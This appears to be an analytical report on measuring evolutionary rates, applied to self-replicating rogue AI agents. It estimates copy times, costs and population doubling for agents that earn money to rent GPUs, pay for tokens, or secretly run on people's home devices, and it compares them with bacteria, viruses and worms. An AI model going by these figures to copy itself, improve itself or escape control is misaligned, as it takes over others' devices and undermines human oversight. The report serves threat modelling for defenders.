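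$$\text{haldanes} = \frac{\ln x_2 - \ln x_1}{s\,g}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the trait, pooled across the two samples, and $g$ is the number of generations.

The two units can rank the same populations in opposite orders. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* uses a generation time of 263 days for its mice, and *Postnatal growth rate varies with latitude in range‐expanding geese* uses 7.5 years for barnacle geese. Suppose that over the same 30 years, the mice in one population become 6% longer and the geese in another 3% longer, and that $s$ is 0.05 in both. (These changes are invented.)

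| | House mice | Barnacle geese |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logarithm of length | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Generations in 30 years | 41.7 | 4 |
| Rate in darwins | 1,940 | 990 |
| Rate in haldanes | 0.028 | 0.148 |

The mice evolve twice as fast as the geese in darwins, but the geese evolve five times as fast as the mice in haldanes. Both results are correct. The rates in darwins indicate which animals will look more different in a few decades if the trends continue, and the rates in haldanes measure how much the animals changed per generation. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* reports rates of 0.011 to 0.126 haldanes in an invasive plant, so the invented geese are changing unusually fast.

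Haldanes are easy to miscalculate. Geiger, Sanchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2023) explain in *Correction* that in their mouse study they had divided each average by its own sample's standard deviation instead of the pooled one. If the average head length stayed at 20 mm, whose logarithm is about 3, but $s$ rose from 0.05 to 0.06, this method would give 60 at the start and 50 at the end, a false shrinkage of ten standard deviations.

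Haldanes also require a reliable generation time. *Life history change in response to fishing and an introduced predator*, a study of an African lake fish, used darwins for two reasons. Nobody had estimated the populations' generation time, and it might have changed dramatically during the study. A lineage of agents that gets better at copying itself would present the same difficulty.

### Why measured rates fall over longer intervals

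The paleontologist Philip Gingerich found that measured rates of evolution are lower when the interval between measurements is longer. *Fluctuating selection* describes this pattern, which holds for intervals of up to about 10 million generations. The rate is almost inversely proportional to the interval, so measuring over a period ten times as long gives about a tenth of the rate and nearly the same total change.

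Evolution can look slower when measured over longer periods, partly because it often reverses. If birds' beaks get 3% deeper in a dry year and 3% shallower in a wet one, yearly measurements show rapid evolution, but a measurement over both years shows almost none. Also, once a change has stopped, dividing it by a longer time gives a lower rate. Haldanes can't entirely remove this problem, because they also divide by elapsed time, counted in generations, although *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* suggests that they avoid it.

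Differences in measurement interval are especially likely to distort comparisons between very different things. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared 573 rates of cultural change, which averaged 4,709 darwins, with 503 rates of biological change, which averaged 3,187. The paper warns that the dependence of biological rates on the interval complicates a direct comparison. The highest rate in either set was about 615,000 darwins. If a lineage of agents raised its success rate from 50% to 55% in 30 days, its rate of change would be 1.2 million darwins. If it then made no progress for the rest of the year, its rate for the whole year would be 95,000 darwins.

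Measured rates of genetic evolution in viruses also fall as the measurement interval lengthens. *Time-Dependent Rate Phenomenon in Viruses* (Aiewsakun and Katzourakis, 2016) collected 396 rate estimates and found that the decline is about equally fast in very different viruses. In *A mechanistic evolutionary model explains the time-dependent pattern of substitution rates* (Ghafari, Simmonds and colleagues, 2021), the measured rate is proportional to the interval raised to the power −0.65, so a rate measured over one year would be about 20 times the rate measured over a century. *Ancient Endogenous Pararetroviruses in Oryza Genomes* reports long-term rates three to four orders of magnitude below short-term ones for one group of plant viruses, with an exponent of −0.64.

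Ghafari and colleagues attribute much of the decline to saturation. When a fast-changing position in the genome has mutated five times, comparing the first and last sequences shows at most one difference there. *Purifying Selection Determines the Short-Term Time Dependency of Evolutionary Rates* attributes the decline over a few months in SARS-CoV-2 and the 2009 influenza virus mainly to harmful mutations that selection had not yet had time to remove. Because rates appear higher over short periods, the Ebola virus seemed early in the 2014 to 2016 epidemic to be evolving about twice as fast as its average across several outbreaks, which led to concern about its mutation rate.

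The pattern is less clear in bacteria. Gibson and Eyre-Walker found lower rates over longer intervals across all their data, but this was largely due to two slow-evolving species. Among the 12 species with several estimates each, the interval made no difference.

Experiments on agents are short, so they are likely to give high rates. In the simulated market with fines for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds, an average of 2.3 percentage points per round. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so over 250 rounds the average gain could be at most 0.25 points per round.

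### Applying these rates to agents

A mutation rate is useful partly because most mutations are the same small size, one letter of DNA. An agent's heritable changes have no standard size. One edit might correct a spelling mistake, and the next might replace the whole scaffold. Counting changed characters or weights can mislead as badly as counting new malware files. A fine-tuning run can alter 27 billion weights and barely affect how the agent behaves, while adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse its behavior.

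Directed variation makes agent and bacterial generations even harder to compare. In *E. coli*, the chance that two given DNA letters both mutate in the same generation is about 6 in 10²⁰, so a lineage that needs both changes will almost certainly acquire them in different generations. An agent that understands its problem can make both changes, and others, in one edit. One generation of agents could therefore contain as much useful change as hundreds of bacterial generations, or it could contain none, because agents often misjudge what will help, as they did in the AIDE² search.

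Agents can also pass on what they learn while running, which affects the conversion between rates. Suppose an agent makes $m$ useful changes when it starts a copy and learns $k$ useful things per day in between, all of which the copy inherits. With a generation time of $T$ days, the rate is

$$\frac{m + kT}{T} = \frac{m}{T} + k \text{ useful changes per day}$$

If $m = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, a lineage with one-day generations gains 1.5 useful changes per day. One with four-day generations gains 0.75, which is more than the 0.38 you would get by dividing the first lineage's rate by four. Generation time has less effect on the daily rate when agents learn more between copies. Lo and Zhao's simulation of inherited learning shows how large the learned part can be.

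### Lineage exponents and generations of different lengths

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs possible successors, and people decide how much computing power its descendants get. That amount is the program's fitness. The total size of a lineage after $s$ generations is the product of its average fitness in each of them:

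$$Z(s) = \bar f_0 \times \bar f_1 \times \dots \times \bar f_{s-1}$$

Harris defines the lineage exponent as the value that $Z(s)^{1/s}$ approaches over many generations. It is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. If average fitness alternates between 2 and 8, the lineage grows 16-fold every two generations, so its exponent is 4.

The exponent can differ greatly from a program's own fitness. A program that gets plenty of computing power but designs poor successors has a low exponent, and its lineage eventually loses out to one with a higher exponent. Fitness need not rise over time in the model, since each program could design a slightly worse one. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies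 itself. An agent that copies its files exactly produces something similar, except that the copy can still edit itself later.

The model leaves out communication between programs and the merging of their code, so it doesn't cover agents that share prompts or adapters. It also gives every generation the same length. This is reasonable when a company runs all the programs on one schedule, but independent lineages could have very different generation times.

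Suppose lineage A triples every 4-day generation, while lineage B grows by a factor of 1.5 every 1-day generation. A grows more per generation, but B grows faster per day, since A's daily growth factor is $3^{1/4} \approx 1.32$.

| Days | Lineage A | Lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 27 | 130 |
| 28 | 2,187 | 85,000 |

To keep up with B, lineage A would have to grow by a factor of $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$ per generation or shorten its generations to 2.7 days. The theory can handle such cases if every step represents the same amount of time. With steps of one day, A's fitness would be 1 for three steps and 3 on the fourth, which gives an exponent of 1.32 and correctly ranks A below B.

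Lineage A might spend its longer generations testing improvements. If its growth factor rose by 10% each generation, from 3 to 3.3 to 3.63, A would grow faster than B from the seventh generation and overtake it after 48 days. A comparison that ended after two weeks would not show this. But by day 48 each lineage would have to contain about 280 million agents, and both would probably have run out of computers long before. A long-run exponent can therefore be a poor forecast even when calculated correctly.

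### What a fair comparison has to report

A claim that one replicator evolves faster than another should come with at least the following:

- the event that counts as a generation, and the average time between such events;
- the rate per generation and the rate per day, with any change in generation time during the measurement;
- how long the measurement lasted, preferably about the same for both replicators;
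- the effect of the changes on something both replicators have, such as their growth rate under stated conditions, and not just the number of mutations, edits or files;
- whether the changes had already spread through selection or had only appeared.

Suppose a population of bacteria with a generation time of 3.6 hours takes 500 generations to raise its growth rate by 10%, and a lineage of agents with a generation time of 15 days takes 5 generations to do the same. The agents adapt 100 times as fast per generation, but both populations need 75 days, so a defender has the same amount of time to respond to either.

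## Estimates for three kinds of agent, compared with bacteria, viruses and malware

How fast an agent copies itself and adapts depends heavily on what it has to copy and who pays for its computing. Three kinds of agent cover most of the range. The first copies only its identity files, about 50 KB of text, and pays a company for the tokens it uses. The second runs a 27-billion-parameter open model on a GPU it rents. The third runs a small model across cheap devices in people's homes, and the devices' owners unknowingly pay for the electricity.

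The copy interval here means the average running time per working copy. For an agent that has to save up, this is also its age when it starts its first copy.

### The rented-GPU agent, step by step

The agent rents an A100 for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and earns $50 a day. It saves enough to pay the copy's first day of rent and then sets the copy up. The set-up times below are partly guesses but are in line with the 54 minutes per copy in the chain across four countries.

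| Step | Time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the money | 67.7 hours | During paid work |
| Renting a second machine | 10 minutes | After saving |
| Installing the software | 20 minutes | After renting |
| Transferring 54 GB at 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | During the installation |
| Loading the model | 5 minutes | After the installation |
| Testing the copy and giving it a task | 5 minutes | After loading |
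| Failed attempts | 30 minutes on average | Before the attempt that works |

The weights arrive while the software is still installing, so the transfer adds no time. One attempt takes 10 + 20 + 5 + 5 = 40 minutes.

The 33% success rate for Qwen3.6-27B is too low here because it includes breaking into the target, which a paying customer with a login doesn't need to do. In the tests by Air and colleagues, 28 runs with this model got full control of the target and 16 of those ended in a working copy, or 0.75 failures per success. If a failure also takes 40 minutes, failures add an average of 30 minutes per working copy, for a total of 70 minutes.

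During those 70 minutes (0.049 days), the agent does no paid work and pays $1.75 in rent for the second machine. If $T$ is the number of days between copies, its income minus its own rent has to cover the copy:

$$50\,(T - 0.049) - 36\,T = 36 + 1.75, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \approx 2.87 \text{ days, or 69 hours}$$

Saving takes 98% of that time. The mean parental age is twice as long, at 5.7 days, because a new agent starts with no savings.

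### Low, central and high estimates

The estimates assume that the two agents that cover their own costs earn $50 a day in the central and high cases and $100 a day in the low case. In the low case, the GPU agent also runs a model compressed to fit on a card that costs $0.22 an hour. In the high case, a copy's first client pays after two weeks, so the parent has to provide 14 days of running costs. The agent that pays for tokens spends $24 a day on them and needs an hour to open new accounts.

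The estimates for the home agent are doubling times of one, three and seven days, derived from the forecast by Zhou and Freeman. If agents rarely stop, dividing a doubling time by $\ln 2$ gives the copy interval.

| Agent | Interval | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity files only | Copy | 9 hours, $24 | 24 hours, $24 | 312 hours, $336 |
| | Prompt edit | 4 hours, $80 | 40 hours, $800 | 160 hours, $3,200 |
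| | Fine-tuning | Impossible without the developer | Impossible without the developer | Impossible without the developer |
| Rented GPU | Copy | 2.6 hours, $6 | 69 hours, $38 | 871 hours, $506 |
| | Prompt edit | 4 hours, $120 | 40 hours, $1,200 | 160 hours, $4,800 |
| | Fine-tuning | 5 hours, $123 | 44 hours, $1,205 | 460 hours, $13,800 |
| Home devices | Copy | 35 hours, $0 | 104 hours, $0 | 242 hours, $0 |
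| | Prompt edit | 18 hours, $0 | 182 hours, $0 | 729 hours, $0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 22 hours, $5 | 2,300 hours, $0 | 22,000 hours, $0 |

The central income estimate may be too high, since the best-documented agents earned $29 to $31 a day. At $30 a day, the agent that pays for tokens could start a copy about every four days, and the one renting an A100 would run out of money.

The prompt-edit rows assume that 20 copies share the test. In the central case, the edit raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, which takes 400 tasks per version to detect. The rate rises to 80% in the low case and only to 55% in the high case. The dollar figures are the running costs of the test, which the agents would pay anyway if the tasks are ordinary paid jobs.

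An agent that pays per token could run all 800 tasks at once and finish in an hour, but it would need the $800 up front. Twenty agents that each have a surplus of $26 a day would together take 37 hours to save that much, so running the tasks at once would gain them almost nothing.

Testing is much slower on home devices. Zhou and Freeman's 15 TV boxes together generate 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a job that takes an hour at 50 tokens per second would take more than five days, and 20 copies would need seven months to finish 800 such jobs. But a home agent has no clients, so it could test its edits on shorter tasks. For the table, each test is assumed to be a 4.6-hour practice run at setting up a model. The 20 copies would still need 300 boxes.

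An edit that helped as much as the notes small models left for later copies would need far fewer runs, about 24 per version, or 11 hours with 20 copies.

In the central case, the rented-GPU agent fine-tunes on public data for 3.6 hours and then spends 40 hours on testing. In the high case, it uses reinforcement learning on real jobs, with 300 one-hour rounds on 20 GPUs followed by a test to detect a small improvement.

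Home devices can barely fine-tune a model. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text. At the speed of the TV boxes, training on 10 million tokens would take 2.4 years. Training can process many tokens at once, so the central case assumes that it runs ten times as fast and takes three months. The low case assumes that the agent obtains $5.40 and rents an A100 for an afternoon.

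### Which inputs change the estimates most

The next table halves and doubles one input at a time for the rented-GPU agent. Each cell gives the result for the halved input first, then the result for the doubled input. The table also includes the population's doubling time, which is 17 days if agents have a death rate of 0.2 per day.

| Input | Copy interval (69 hours) | Selection cycle (40 hours) | Doubling time (17 days) |
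|---|---|---|---|
| Income, $50 a day | Never; 16 hours | No change | Dies out; 20 hours |
| Rent, $1.50 an hour | 16 hours; never | No change | 20 hours; dies out |
| Bandwidth, 1 Gbit/s | No change | No change | No change |
| Trials per version, 400 | No change | 20 hours; 80 hours | No change |
| Death rate, 0.2 per day | No change | No change | 5 days; population shrinks |

Income and rent matter most for copying because the agent pays for each copy from the small difference between them. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour in May. At $1, the agent starts a copy every 25 hours, and at $2, every 26 days. Air and colleagues also give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100s that run the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so an agent on that model would have to earn at least $120 a day before it could save anything.

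Bandwidth makes no difference because the weights arrive before the software is ready, even at half the speed. Only the number of trials changes the selection cycle.

The death rate affects neither interval, but it determines whether the population grows. With a copy every 69 hours, the population shrinks if agents last less than about 4.1 days on average. Defenders could therefore do more to stop the spread by finding agents a day or two sooner than by slowing file transfers.

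The agent that pays for tokens is about as sensitive to prices. If token prices doubled, its copy interval would rise from 24 hours to 25 days. For the home agent, the number of devices per copy matters most. If it gains one box every 6 hours, collecting 15 boxes takes 90 hours. Sending a 15 GB compressed model over a home connection and generating the set-up text adds about 6 hours. A model that fit on five boxes would cut the total from 96 hours to 36 or less.

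### Published growth estimates for rogue agents

Few published figures are available to check these estimates against, and none comes from a real population. The fastest comes from Palisade's public simulator, in which Claude Opus 4.6 makes 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. Starting from one agent, that is a doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as a theoretical upper bound.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario supported by forecasts, describes far slower growth. It has about 100,000 rogue AIs running in November 2026 and about 1 million in early 2027. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so over three to five months the doubling time is roughly four to six weeks. Most of these agents work for money and spend most of it on more computing, so they resemble the rented-GPU agent. That agent's population doubles every 17 days in the central case, but raising the death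 rate from 0.2 to 0.22 per day would lengthen this to 32 days. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the death rate, agreement with the scenario would be very weak evidence that the estimate is right.

The scenario was also much too early, since no public report yet documents even one self-sustaining population.

One part of it is still useful for thinking about weights. The rogue agents can fine-tune themselves, but their biggest improvement comes when a stolen frontier model leaks and quickly replaces most of the population. Agents that run open models could switch to a better one as soon as somebody releases it. The download would take minutes, and the developer would already have done the months of training, but the agents would still need to check that the new model can copy itself.

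### Agents beside bacteria, viruses and malware

The comparison table lists the time per copy (or per cell division or infection), the time a useful variant takes to become common after it first appears, and the average time between useful variants.

For the agents, an edit becomes common when it passes its test and the agent sends it to its relatives. For bacteria and viruses, the table assumes that a variant has a 10% advantage per generation and rises from 1% of the population to half, which takes

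$$\frac{\ln 99}{0.1} \approx 46 \text{ generations}$$

The estimated wait between useful edits is based on the earlier example's assumption that a lineage adopts 5.6 useful edits for every 100 it tests. Each test takes half as long as a first comparison, because the results for the current prompt already exist. With 20-hour tests, the wait is 20 / 0.056 ≈ 357 hours, or 15 days. With the home agent's 91-hour tests, it is 68 days. "Measured" means that the time was observed directly, "inferred" that it follows from other measurements, and "assumed" that at least one important input is a guess.

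| Replicator | Time per copy | Time for a useful variant to become common | Time between useful variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter agent, prepared machines | 54 minutes, measured | Not known | Not known |
| Agent in the Toronto network | 100 hours, inferred | Not known | Not known |
| Agent with identity files only | 24 hours, assumed | 40 hours, assumed | 15 days, assumed |
| Agent on a rented GPU | 69 hours, assumed | 40 hours, assumed | 15 days, assumed |
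| Agent on home devices | 104 hours, assumed | 182 hours, assumed | 68 days, assumed |
| *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes, measured | 15 hours, assumed | Not estimated |
| *E. coli* in nature | 15 hours, inferred | 29 days, assumed | Not estimated |
| *S. aureus* in the nose | 3.4 hours, inferred | 7 days, assumed | Not estimated |
| HIV, cell to cell | 2.6 days, inferred | 4 months, assumed | Not estimated |
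| SARS-CoV-2 (Omicron), person to person | 3.0 days, inferred | 4.5 months, assumed | Not estimated |
| Slammer | 12 seconds, inferred | No variants | No variants |
| Code Red | 53 minutes, inferred | Under a day, measured | 6 days, measured |
| Conficker | Not known | Not known | 34 days, measured |

Agents copy themselves more slowly than *E. coli* divides, both in the laboratory (54 minutes against 20) and outside it (69 hours against 15). Comparisons that mix the two settings give conflicting results. Agents appear to reproduce 17 times as fast as bacteria if the 54-minute copy is compared with *E. coli* in nature, but to take about 200 times as long if the 69-hour figure is compared with *E. coli* in broth.

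The three agents would take one to four days per copy, which is closer to the time an infection takes to pass between cells or people than to the time a bacterium takes to divide. They would be much slower than fast computer worms such as Slammer, which infected another machine about 20,000 times as quickly as the rented-GPU agent would start a copy.

The rented-GPU agent takes more than four times as long as *E. coli* in nature to make a copy, but a useful edit becomes common in its lineage about 17 times as fast. A useful variant in bacteria spreads mostly by its descendants outnumbering the rest, while an agent can send a tested edit to all its relatives in seconds. If the edit spread only through copying, with the same 10% advantage, it would take 46 generations of 5.7 days, or almost nine months, to become common.

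The 10% advantage is a convenient round number, and the biological figures in the second column and the agents' 40 hours all depend on it. For example, a drug-resistant strain of HIV in a treated patient might have an advantage of 100% per generation and become common in 12 days.

Malware is the best comparison for the time between useful variants, because people also change it deliberately. For the two agents that cover their own costs, this time is 15 days, which is between the times for Code Red and Conficker. However, an edit that raises an agent's success rate by ten percentage points may be a smaller step than a new way to spread, so agents might need several edits to match one new version of Conficker.
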